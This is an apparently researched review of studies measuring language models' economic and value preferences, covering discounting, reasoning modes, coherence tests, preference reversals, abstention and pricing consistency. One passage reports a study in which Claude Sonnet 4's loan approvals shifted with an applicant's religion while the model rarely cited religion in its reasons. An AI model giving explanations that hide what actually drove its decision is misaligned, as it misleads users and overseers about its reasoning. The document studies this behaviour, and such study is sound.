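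Wang (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that predicting a person's choice and writing a plausible reason for it is not enough to explain it, though the reason may be a useful hypothesis. To bring reasons closer to human behaviour, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained models to write reasoning that leads to accurate predictions of people's risky choices. Wang objects that such reasoning could still be a rationalisation that happens to support the right prediction.

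Goli and Singh have not yet shown that their method produces new hypotheses. Risk, urgency and opportunity cost are familiar ideas in research on patience, and asking a model once why people prefer money sooner might produce the same list. Using only four topics also makes discovery harder, because the topics reflect what thousands of explanations have in common, while a new idea would more likely appear in a few dozen.

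The hypotheses also need to be more precise. Goli and Singh suggest that the increase in text about risk at longer delays could help explain why people's discount rates differ between short and long delays. This explanation works only if the perceived risk builds up unevenly, for instance because people have a fixed doubt about any later payment. A constant yearly risk of not being paid would raise the discount rate equally at every delay. The table shows the rates that someone with a discount rate of 28% would appear to have, assuming they consider the sooner reward safe.

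| Belief about the later payment | Apparent rate, 6-month delay | Apparent rate, 36-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 28% | 28% |
| 10% risk of non-payment each year | 42% | 42% |
| 10% risk of non-payment, whatever the delay | 58% | 33% |

A proper follow-up could begin with a current model and adapt the method of *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model propose factors that might affect decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, then created paired versions of each case that differed in one factor. In one test, a sentence giving a loan applicant a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

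For choices about patience, the paired prompts could include a statement that payment is guaranteed, that the participant has no urgent bills, or that there is no way to invest the smaller sum. Each statement should increase the share of choices for the later payment if its topic affects the decision. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, apply the same principle to many kinds of unexpected behaviour. They test even convincing explanations by checking whether an edit to the prompt changes the behaviour.

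The decisive test requires human participants. Researchers could randomly give some of them a credible payment guarantee, offer all of them delays of 6 and 36 months, and pay out some of their choices. If people have a fixed doubt about later payments, the guarantee should lower their discount rates much more at 6 months than at 36. If they see a constant yearly risk, the guarantee should lower both rates by about the same amount. Running the experiment in strong- and weak-marking languages would also test Goli and Singh's account of the language groups, because the guarantee should narrow any gap in patience that comes from aversion to uncertainty about payment.

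Researchers should decide on these predictions before collecting the data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) distinguishes confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis chosen in advance, from discovery-oriented research, which looks for effects that support any of many possible hypotheses. Goli and Singh compared topics across many delays, interest rates and languages, so some of the patterns they found may be due to chance. To find out whether the explanations are worth collecting, researchers could also test hypotheses from a literature review and from a single request to the model, then compare how many from each of the three sources are confirmed in human participants.

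## Newer models tested with reasoning switched on and off

In 2023, GPT-4 became more patient when it explained its choices before making them. Its discount rate moved closer to people's, and its choices responded more steeply to the interest rate. These changes don't have to occur together. Suppose a model's erratic answers imply a discount rate of 180%, while people discount at 30%. Reasoning could remove the errors but leave the rate at 180%, making the model more consistent but no more like people. It could also lower the rate to 3%, making the model too patient to stand in for people.

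Putting Goli and Singh's 63 questions to a current model, with reasoning switched off and then on, would be the most direct way to test whether the 2023 result holds for newer models. The newer studies use different questions, and most of them measure consistency. A gain in consistency does little to show whether the average preference changed or whether the answers came closer to people's.

### Coherence in one-letter answers

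Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that language models have coherent values, and that coherence grows as models become more capable. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models to choose which of two outcomes they preferred and to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments, they asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order.

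To test for coherence, they fitted a utility model in which the value of each outcome $x$ varies around a mean $\mu_x$ with a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted utilities predicted choices better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Circular preferences also became rarer, and fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models.

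All of this evidence comes from direct one-letter answers by models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when they translated the questions, reworded them, changed the option labels or added long passages of unrelated software text. The utilities correlated highly across all these versions, but none of the prompts asked the model to reason first. High correlations are also easy to get when the outcomes are as unequal as a kayak and an asteroid impact. Goli and Singh found differences between languages in close trade-offs, and such differences would barely change a correlation over hundreds of very unequal outcomes.

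Mazeika and colleagues also measured discounting. They offered models 1,000 dollars now or between half and thirty times as much after 1 to 60 months, and estimated the later sum that each model valued as highly as the 1,000 dollars. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fitted the exponential curve that Goli and Singh had assumed for GPT-4 poorly. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward after $n$ months keeps this fraction of its value:

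$$\frac{1}{1+kn}$$

The implied yearly rate then depends on the delay. With $k = 0.1$, chosen only for illustration, it is 214% over one month, 120% over a year and 48% over five years. If GPT-4 also discounted this way, the single rates that Goli and Singh estimated partly reflect the delays they chose.

People often discount hyperbolically, so GPT-4o resembled them even without any reasoning. But the immediate reward allows for present bias, which Goli and Singh had excluded. Mazeika and colleagues also left models without a consistent discount curve out of the main analysis, so the result describes the shape of the curve for models that were already fairly orderly.

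### Seven versions of the same outcome

Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is fairly easy, so *Incoherent Values?* changes the outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took outcomes from the list in *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. One example in the instructions went from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. GPT-5.5 then checked that the steps were in the right order, and 100 of 146 ladders passed the full audit.

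The researchers compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose the ladder's version. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement produced a curve of seven shares, so each model had 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the share never falls from one step to the next:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

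The paper gives an example of each result:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Fails | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

The second curve fails because of the two-point dip at step 5. (With 20 answers per question, the smallest real dip would be five points.)

When the researchers offered GPT-5.4 two versions from the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 99.0% of the time with reasoning off and 99.4% with it on, so disagreement about which version is better cannot explain many failures. The model was inconsistent only when it had to weigh each version against something else.

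### Ordered curves with reasoning off and on

Six models were tested with reasoning on and with it off. The table also shows how many curves had a reliable trend, according to a statistical test on the individual answers.

| Model | Ordered curves, off | Ordered curves, on | Reliable trend, off | Reliable trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
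| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning made a larger difference than size. Nano with reasoning had more ordered curves than the standard model without it, and Mini did better than the standard model in both modes. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model with no reasoning mode, reached 60.0%. These results count against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. However, developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, so the effect of size is hard to isolate.

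The benefit of reasoning is much less certain outside the GPT-5.4 family. Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super gained a few points, but GLM-4.5 lost almost nine. On average, the three models got slightly worse. All three started above 70%, so they had less room to improve than the GPT-5.4 models, but that cannot explain why GLM-4.5 got worse.

Because the prompt changed along with the mode, reasoning mode may not deserve all the credit for the gains.

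### Small dips and flat curves

The strict test treats a tiny dip like a complete reversal, so the researchers also use isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. For the failing example, it replaces 50% and 48% with 49% and 49%. The adjusted curve explains more than 99.9% of the variation in the original, so the failure is trivial.

The models look much more orderly by this measure. Their average fit was 0.932 out of 1, although on average only 59.5% of curves passed the strict test. Reasoning still improved the fit of all three GPT-5.4 models (from 0.853 to 0.928 in Nano), so the strict test alone does not explain their gains. GLM-4.5's fit barely changed.

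The rule was harsh on the base version of GLM-4.5, which has had no training beyond its initial training on text. Only 10.1% of its curves passed, although its isotonic fit of 0.964 was slightly better than that of GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning. The researchers scored this model from its token probabilities instead of 20 replies, so even a tiny dip could make a curve fail.

Chance can also produce dips. If the shares in the passing example were a model's true probabilities and each of the 20 answers were an independent draw, a rerun would pass less than half of the time, even though the underlying preferences are perfectly ordered. The researchers report that most shares were close to 0% or 100%, which limits this problem. But a model can also pass more often by choosing more firmly, without any change in what it values.

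A pass rate also exaggerates occasional dips, because one dip in six steps is enough to fail. If dips were independent, GPT-5.4 Mini's 74.3% would mean a dip at about 5% of steps, and Nano's 25.3% a dip at about 20%. A model that dips at one step in twenty could still have very few circular preferences. The disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues is therefore partly about how strict a test of coherence should be.

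The opposite weakness, which has received less attention, is that a completely flat curve counts as ordered because its share never falls. A flat curve is often the right result. For example, a model that would rather prevent a war than own a generator should choose that however good the generator is. But a flat curve is also an easy way to pass, and reliable trends became less common with reasoning in all six models. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the most ordered curves and the fewest with a reliable trend. At least 22% of its curves were ordered but had no reliable trend.

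Flat curves cannot account for Nano's whole gain. With reasoning on, 23.2% of its curves lacked a reliable trend. Even if all of those were ordered, another 35.0% of its curves were ordered and had one, compared with at most 25.3% with reasoning off. The same calculation is inconclusive for Mini and the standard model, so the published averages do not show how much of their improvement came from the model ignoring differences between versions.

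The researchers suggest that reasoning brings out values a model already has, because it helped least on the topics where models were least coherent. GPT-5.4's share of ordered curves rose from 7% to 10% on religion, but from 56% to 90% on life and species. However, the test had only one ladder on religion, which gives 30 curves, so the rise was from two ordered curves to three. Life and species had four ladders. This is too little evidence to show whether reasoning reveals preferences or creates them, especially as Nano, the least coherent of the six models, gained the most.

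The pass rates also don't show whether the average preference changed. A model could switch from favouring economic growth to favouring animal welfare and have equally ordered curves before and after. The test had no human respondents either, so its results concern only consistency.

### Risky choices and agreement with people

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* compares 20 models with 360 Americans on three pairs of gambles, presented as gains or as losses. In one pair, the choice was between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so a chooser who cares only about the average payoff takes it.

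Three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved much like this payoff maximiser. Across all the questions, their choices correlated with its choices at 0.86 to 1, while the correlations for the leading conversational models were below 0.5. People's choices correlated with the payoff maximiser's at only 0.14. No leading model's choices correlated with people's above 0.42, and the reasoning models were less like people than the conversational ones.

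In 2023, reasoning had made GPT-4's choices more like people's. The contrast with the newer results probably comes from the questions. GPT-4 had been far less patient than people, so becoming more willing to wait in return for high interest also made it more like them. In the gambles, people depart from the payoff-maximising rule, so a model that follows the rule more closely becomes less like them. The researchers selected gambles that bring out these departures, so the disagreement may be larger than it would be on everyday choices.

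The ranking was different for consistency. The order of the options and whether the choice was framed as a gain or a loss affected people much less than they affected conversational models. People resembled the reasoning models in this respect, although a model can match people's consistency and still make different choices.

Agreement between models and people can also change because people choose differently. In another version, lists of past payoffs replaced the stated probabilities. People then chose more like the payoff maximiser, which probably explains why the reasoning models' choices correlated more with theirs, even though the models had moved slightly away from maximising payoffs.

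The researchers fitted a four-parameter model of risky choice to separate what a language model prefers from how consistently it acts on that preference. The table gives three of the parameters for two pairs of open-weight models, estimated from questions with stated probabilities. A language model with higher decisiveness more often picks the option it values more, even when the difference is small. The fit capped decisiveness at 1,000.

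| Model | Attitude to risk | Probability weighting | Decisiveness for gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.75 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.94 | 0.85 | 56 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.87 | 0.81 | 726 |

The versions trained to reason had similar tastes and were more than ten times as decisive. If these estimates are right, the main effect is greater consistency. However, three pairs of gambles are little evidence for estimating four parameters. A different version of the statistical model fit about as well but lowered the estimate of people's attitude to risk from 0.87 to 0.04, so the finding about decisiveness is safer than the finding that tastes stayed the same.

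These are also separately trained models, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a user switches reasoning off in a single one.

### Asking for an explanation as well

The same study separately tested the effect of asking for an explanation. One prompt asked only for "A" or "B", another asked for the letter "plus one brief sentence for explanation", and a third asked for the letter plus a brief mathematical explanation.

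For most conversational models, asking for one sentence brought choices closer to the payoff maximiser's, and asking for mathematics often undid some of that improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices moved away from the payoff maximiser's with either request. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed, but asking for mathematics shifted Qwen3 30B Thinking and Olmo 3 32B Think.

These results probably reflect the wording of the request more than the reasons the model gave. Both prompts mention the letter first, so a conversational model may well have chosen before it wrote any explanation. If so, the explanation couldn't have influenced the choice, and the wording of the request must have caused the shift. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate explaining before a choice from explaining after it.

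The gap Goli and Singh found between standard and chain-of-thought conjoint with GPT-4 may be much smaller for reasoning models, which can reason under either prompt. These models' stability on risky choices suggests this, but delayed rewards would need to be tested separately.

### Delayed rewards

*Sparks of Rationality* comes closest to Goli and Singh's question, because it includes delayed rewards and switches reasoning on and off in the same models. It also tests four standard requirements of rational choice, such as having no circular preferences, and models met them more often when they reasoned. The prompts for two of the four requirements told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so those results mostly show that reasoning helped models pursue a stated goal, which reflects ability more than preference.

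For delayed rewards, the researchers offered a smaller sum soon or a larger one after up to 180 days, and fitted this equation to the choices:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{later})}{P(\text{sooner})} = b_0 + b_d\,d + b_p\,r$$

Here $d$ is the delay and $r$ is the premium for waiting, so $r = 0.2$ means that the later sum is 20% larger. The two options are equally likely when

$$r = -\frac{b_0 + b_d\,d}{b_p}$$

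A respondent who dislikes waiting and likes money has a negative $b_d$ and a positive $b_p$, so the required premium rises with the delay. In Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, the premium fell as the delay grew, even though reasoning had made the model better at meeting the general requirements of rational choice.

The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern in both modes, and switching reasoning on changed the premium it required at a given delay. All questions used the same instruction template, so this change is easier to attribute to reasoning than the gains in *Incoherent Values?*. The change supports one part of the 2023 finding, that reasoning can alter the average preference between sooner and later rewards. But this result comes from one small model, and several others showed no orderly discounting pattern to compare.

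The offers also make the patience of these models hard to measure. In one of the two sets of questions, the smallest premium was about 17% and the longest wait was 42 days, a return of more than 280% a year. Anyone with a discount rate in the usual human range would accept every offer in that set, so the answers can reveal extreme impatience or mistakes but not whether a model's discount rate is 5% or 50%.

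A model can correctly work out which option is better and still not choose it. In one published reasoning text, Qwen3-8B had to choose between 100 dollars today and 105 dollars tomorrow. It calculated that at a realistic interest rate, 100 dollars would grow to only 100.05 dollars by the next day, so waiting was better. It then went back and forth about the missing interest rate and answered "Indifferent", although 5 percent a day compounds to more than five billion percent a year. If the model also answered "Indifferent" with the options reversed, its answers to this question would be perfectly consistent.

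Reasoning didn't reliably make the models' answers more like people's on other tasks either. People usually ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B reversed this pattern, giving an average selling price of $5.17 for everyday items and a buying price of $7.89.

### Patience when every model gives reasons

Fish and colleagues, who had sixteen models choose for a user and give reasons, also measured how consistent each model was. For every delay, they plotted how often the model chose the later payment as that payment grew. A consistent chooser always takes the 100 dollars when the later payment is below some amount and always waits when it is above, so its plot is a single step. They then found the interest rate whose steps best fit the model's choices. The reliability score is 1 minus the average distance remaining between those steps and the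 choices.

A model that chose at random would score about 0.5, because its share of later choices would be halfway between the two levels of the step. Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.8, and newer models tended to score higher. Most current models therefore have a fairly stable answer to this question when they give reasons.

Every prompt asked for reasons, so the results don't show that giving reasons caused that stability. Without an answer-only version for comparison, the improvement over time could come from better reasoning, better arithmetic or training unrelated to either. The sixteen models also included both conversational models and models trained to reason.

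Fish and colleagues tested how much the wording mattered by telling six of the models the user's name, using 36 different names. The names had no significant effect on the implied interest rates, and differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation. This suggests that small changes to a prompt matter little, but it doesn't show that the models would choose the same way if the prompt also asked for an explanation. A name gives a model little reason to choose differently, while a request for an explanation changes how it produces the answer.

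The rates, 3.8% to 11.4%, are near the low end of the human rates that Goli and Singh cite, and appear closer to people's rates than GPT-4's were in 2023. But the models were choosing on behalf of a user, and someone might expect roughly the same rates from savings or investments. A model that applied a textbook rule about interest would therefore give rates in this range without estimating how patient people are.

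### What a rerun would need

Repeating the 2023 experiment unchanged would probably not settle the question. A current model that discounts at 4% should accept all of Goli and Singh's offers, because their lowest interest rate was 5%, and one that discounts at 11% should accept 71% of them. The experiment would barely detect changes within this range, so a new version needs several interest rates below 10%, as well as some between 100% and 200% in case newer models are still as impatient as the earlier ones.

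It should also combine each prompt with each mode:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a number only | Standard conjoint as in 2023 | Reasoning without a request for it |
| Explain, then choose | Chain-of-thought conjoint as in 2023 | Both |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of asking for an explanation, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the reasoning mode. Estimating a discount rate and a noise parameter for each of the four conditions would distinguish changes in patience from changes in consistency.

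To find out whether the model had become more like people, the researchers would have to ask people the same questions and tell the model to predict their answers. They could also have the model choose for a user, since a model that has learned to give good financial advice might be very patient in that role and still correctly predict that many people would take the money sooner.

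## Choices, ratings, prices and the option to abstain

Goli and Singh varied whether GPT-4 explained itself before it answered, but they always asked it to choose. They could also have asked it how many tokens next month would be worth as much as 2,000 tokens in thirteen months, or let it answer that the two rewards were equally good. If GPT-4 had a settled preference, its ranking should be the same for all of these questions. Psychologists found more than fifty years ago that people often rank the same options differently when the question changes.

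### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Suppose one gamble offers an 80% chance of 30 dollars and another offers a 20% chance of 120 dollars. Both are worth 24 dollars on average. Many people choose the safer gamble when they can take only one. If researchers then ask them for a selling price for each gamble, many of the same people set a higher price for the riskier one.

*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) traced this preference reversal to the way people set prices. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the bet's other features. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the amount to win dominates prices but not choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference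 in Gambling*.

The economists Grether and Plott ran the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. The reversals persisted, and according to Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), their paper ended up drawing economists' attention to the phenomenon.

*The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) attributes the reversals mainly to people overpricing long shots. Because a price is an amount of money, people give a bet's payoff more weight when they price the bet than when they choose between bets. The paper explains a reversal involving delayed payments the same way. If this also holds for language models, GPT-4 should look more patient when it prices the two token rewards than when it chooses between them, because pricing would favour the larger one.

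In 2026, a preregistered experiment repeated the gamble test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a safer bet and a long shot. In each new conversation, a model either chose between the two gambles in a pair or gave a selling price for one of them. Each model did each task ten times.

Since no single conversation contained both a choice and a price, the experiment compared the two sets of answers. Let $c$ be the share of choices that went to the safer bet. Let $v$ be the chance that the safer bet had the higher price, counting ties as half. The chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices disagree is

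$$c(1-v) + (1-c)v$$

The first term is the human pattern of choosing the safer bet but putting a higher price on the long shot. If a model chose the safer bet 80% of the time but priced it higher 35% of the time, the two terms would be 52% and 7%, which add up to 59%.

The average was 48.4% at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The models rarely made this kind of error on eight other pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare the numbers when there was no trade-off.

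Most of the disagreements went in the same direction, although the overall rate of 48.4% is close to the 50% expected from coin-flipping. In 38.9% of pairs, the models showed the human pattern of choosing the safer bet but pricing the other one higher, and in 9.5% they did the opposite. The difference between the formula's two terms is $c - v$, so the models chose the safer bet about 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. At the highest reasoning settings, the gap was still 20 points. Pairing answers from separate conversations can't create this gap, because it would be zero if choices and prices favoured the safer bet equally often. But models have learned from text that describes preference reversals, so they may be reproducing a well-known result.

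### One preference with two amounts of noise

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gap between choices and prices can arise when one kind of answer is noisier than the other, even if the preference hasn't changed.

Suppose a person values a lottery at 20 dollars and can have 22 dollars for certain instead. When choosing, the person compares the 22 dollars with $20 + \varepsilon_c$, where $\varepsilon_c$ is a random error. When pricing the lottery, the person states $20 + \varepsilon_v$, where $\varepsilon_v$ is a separate random error. Both errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 dollar for choices and 4 dollars for prices. The person then takes the certain sum 98% of the time but prices the lottery below 22 dollars only 69% of the time, a 29-point gap due entirely to noise.

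However, if errors in either direction are equally likely, noise cannot put the two shares on opposite sides of 50%. A person who values the lottery at less than 22 dollars will favour the certain sum more than half the time, whichever way the researcher asks.

Studies of people can seldom apply this rule directly, because they collect few answers from each person and average over people with different tastes. The average can cross 50% even if no individual does. Suppose 60% of people prefer the certain sum, and they choose it 90% of the time and price it higher 60% of the time. If the other 40% favour it 10% of the time with either method, the population as a whole chooses it 58% of the time but prices it higher only 40% of the time.

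O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments on people. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise, a statistical test rejected stable preferences in only 20% of the experiments, which mostly shows how weak the usual comparison is. When they used richer data, in which the same people both chose and gave valuations, and assumed bell-shaped errors, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. The deviations had no consistent direction, so they did not support the usual view that people are more cautious when they choose than when they set prices.

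The stricter test is easier to run on language models, since a researcher can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times. A model that chooses the safer bet 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time fails the 50% rule. A model that does so 90% and 61% of the time passes, although its 29-point gap is about the same size as the average gap in the gambles experiment at the lowest reasoning settings.

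The averages from that experiment narrow down the noise explanation, although they do not show how many gamble pairs crossed 50%. Noisier prices pull $v$ towards 50%, which produces the human pattern when the model prefers the safer bet and the opposite pattern when it prefers the long shot. Noise in prices could therefore explain the lopsided result only if the models preferred the safer bet in most pairs.

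### What happens to "equal" and "it depends"

Forced choice also hides how often a model has no clear preference. *Mind the Gap* measured how much this matters by comparing the values 24 models favoured in the abstract with the values behind their choices in concrete dilemmas.

In the abstract questions, each model chose which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority. The paper ranked sixteen values by how often each won. For the dilemmas, each model chose between two actions in 3,000 situations, and each choice counted as a win for the values that supported the chosen action. The table shows the rank correlation between the two lists.

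| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" or "depends" allowed | Forced choice | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" or "depends" allowed | "Equal" or "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Two unrelated rankings of sixteen items correlate above 0.5 or below -0.5 about one time in twenty. Llama's correlation of 0.2 is therefore consistent with no relationship, while 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. A researcher could conclude that Llama acts on its stated values or that it does not, depending on whether the abstract questions let it abstain.

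The paper drops every "equal" and "depends" before it ranks the values. It explains the higher agreement by arguing that a forced answer is mostly noise when the model barely leans either way, so dropping such answers leaves the stronger preferences. That seems plausible. Treating abstract questions and dilemmas differently is also reasonable, because "it depends" is often the best answer to an abstract question about privacy and truthfulness, which lacks the deciding details that a dilemma supplies.

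The same rule becomes a problem when models abstain most of the time. Sixteen values form 240 ordered pairs, and asking about each pair in five wordings gives 1,200 answers per model. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of these answers were neutral. At 95%, only 60 answers remain, and each value appears in about seven or eight of them. The comparison left out models with more than 99% neutral answers, but at 99% the ranking of all sixteen values would be based on twelve answers. Some models abstained just as often in the dilemmas, where the Mistral 3 8B models gave a neutral reply nearly every time.

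Dropping "it depends" answers also means that values are no longer all compared against the same competitors. Suppose a model always puts privacy above creativity but says "it depends" whenever privacy meets any other value. Privacy then wins every comparison that counts, so it ranks above truthfulness, which wins 20 of 25 against strong competitors. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that a model acts against its stated values, because the rankings may contain too little information to agree.

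The option to abstain affects which models look most consistent. Among sixteen models with a published capability score, agreement rose with capability when only the abstract questions allowed abstention (a correlation of 0.58). When every question required a choice, the correlation was −0.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The paper recommends that researchers account for neutral answers instead of discarding them. For example, they could report how often each model abstains when asked in the abstract, how often it abstains in dilemmas, and how often its answers agree when it takes a side in both. Goli and Singh could not have measured either abstention rate, because they scripted a reply in which GPT promised to choose an option.

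### Ratings and free answers

A model that rates each option separately can express indifference by giving two options the same rating. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested whether such ratings predict choices. They put 5,144 situations to 35 versions of open-weight models, including 15 not trained to follow instructions. Each model rated every prepared response separately on a six-step scale, chose between the responses presented in both orders, and wrote its own answer.

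Each choice scored 1 if the model picked the response it had rated higher, 0 if it picked the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. Only 17 of the 35 versions gave enough usable answers. All 17 scored above the chance level of 0.5 in each of the four collections of situations, with a median of about 0.73, and ten passed all the study's statistical checks.

A score of 0.73 could mean that a model often contradicts its own ratings or that the ratings are too coarse. A model that gave both options the same rating in half of the pairs and always chose the higher-rated option in the rest would score 0.75. Reporting ties separately would show which explanation fits.

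Ratings and comparisons sometimes clearly contradict each other. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its comparisons. GLM-4.7's own answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

Chetvergov and colleagues also used software to score ratings, choices and free answers on ten broad values, such as security and benevolence. The value rankings from ratings and choices had a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation with free answers was lower, at 0.43 for ratings and 0.50 for choices. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, since one program found no values in nearly half of the free answers, while another found several in almost every one. No model had enough scorable text in all four collections to support the claim that its free answers shared a value profile with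 its ratings or choices.

In one experiment, each model chose between its own free answer and prepared responses, with each pair shown in both orders. A model scored 1 when it chose its own answer both times, −1 when it chose the prepared response both times, and 0 when the order changed its choice. The median score was 0.79, which a model would get by choosing its own answer both times in 85% of comparisons and the prepared response both times in 6%. All 17 models with enough data preferred their own answers.

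This result suggests that a model forced to choose between two options would often prefer a third that it wrote itself. The model may favour text in its own style, though, so the result doesn't prove that it endorses the content more strongly.

### Prices that should add up

Dollar answers allow a stricter check than ratings, because they should agree in size as well as in order. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. The other showed two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

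Suppose a model says that a user would pay up to 400 dollars for flight A and 460 dollars for flight B, and that the listed prices are 300 and 340 dollars. Flight A then leaves the user 100 dollars better off and flight B 120 dollars, so B could cost 20 dollars more before the user became indifferent. In general, if the highest prices are $U_A$ and $U_B$ and the listed prices are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the answer to the second question should be

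$$(U_B - p_B) - (U_A - p_A)$$

If the model instead answers that B must become 30 dollars cheaper, the two questions imply different flights.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. Depending on the model, the two methods differed by more than sampling error could explain in between 41.7% (Qwen 3.6 27B) and 87.5% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the 48 comparisons. The methods usually agreed about which offer was better but disagreed about how much better. They clearly favoured different offers in only one to six comparisons per model.

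Unequal noise is a weaker explanation here than for the gambles, because Ford and colleagues compared averages. Errors that average out to zero leave both averages correct, no matter how noisy one kind of answer is.

The number of significant disagreements is a poor guide to which model is most consistent, because noise affects the count. Qwen had the fewest, but when Ford and colleagues fitted the best single set of dollar values to each model's answers, Qwen had the largest error for hotels, at 44.9% of the typical price. Its answers probably varied more between calls, which would make a disagreement harder to establish.

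The test also assumes that each dollar added to the price lowers an offer's value by one dollar. A user with a firm budget of 400 dollars might pay at most 400 dollars for either of two rooms, yet still prefer one by 50 dollars. This user's two answers should disagree. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their test excludes binding budgets. They also did not ask people the same questions, and people are inconsistent about what they would pay too.

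Researchers can infer a model's price from the offers it accepts or rejects instead of asking for it. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between 0.10 and 1,000 euros to accept an inconvenience. It fitted a smooth curve to each model's decisions and defined the price as the payment the model would accept half of the time. But some models suddenly became less willing to accept at 10, 100 or 1,000 euros. When acceptance falls as the payment rises, a model can have several prices by this definition, and a smooth curve gives only one.

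### How much of a preference depends on the method

These studies used different models, options and questions, so comparing them can't show how much of a measured preference comes from the elicitation method. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) kept the models and options fixed and changed only the method. It is part of research on model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. Its 15 outcomes include shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations.

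Hung put all 15 outcomes to eight models with five methods and repeated everything five times:

| Method | What the model does | Calls per model and round | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two described outcomes | 60 | 2,400 |
| Numerical ramp | Collects points until a cost, graded in numbers, is too high | 75 | 3,000 |
| Verbal ramp | Does the same with a cost graded in words | 60 | 2,400 |
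| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth another | 60 | 2,400 |
| Self-prediction | Predicts a choice it is about to make | 30 | 1,200 |
| All methods | | 285 | 11,400 |

Each model received 285 calls per round, so eight models and five rounds took 11,400 calls. The design needs only 3,000 scores, one for each combination of model, method, outcome and round, but most scores require several answers. For example, Hung had to ask about five levels of cost for each of the 15 outcomes to find where a model stops collecting points on the numerical ramp.

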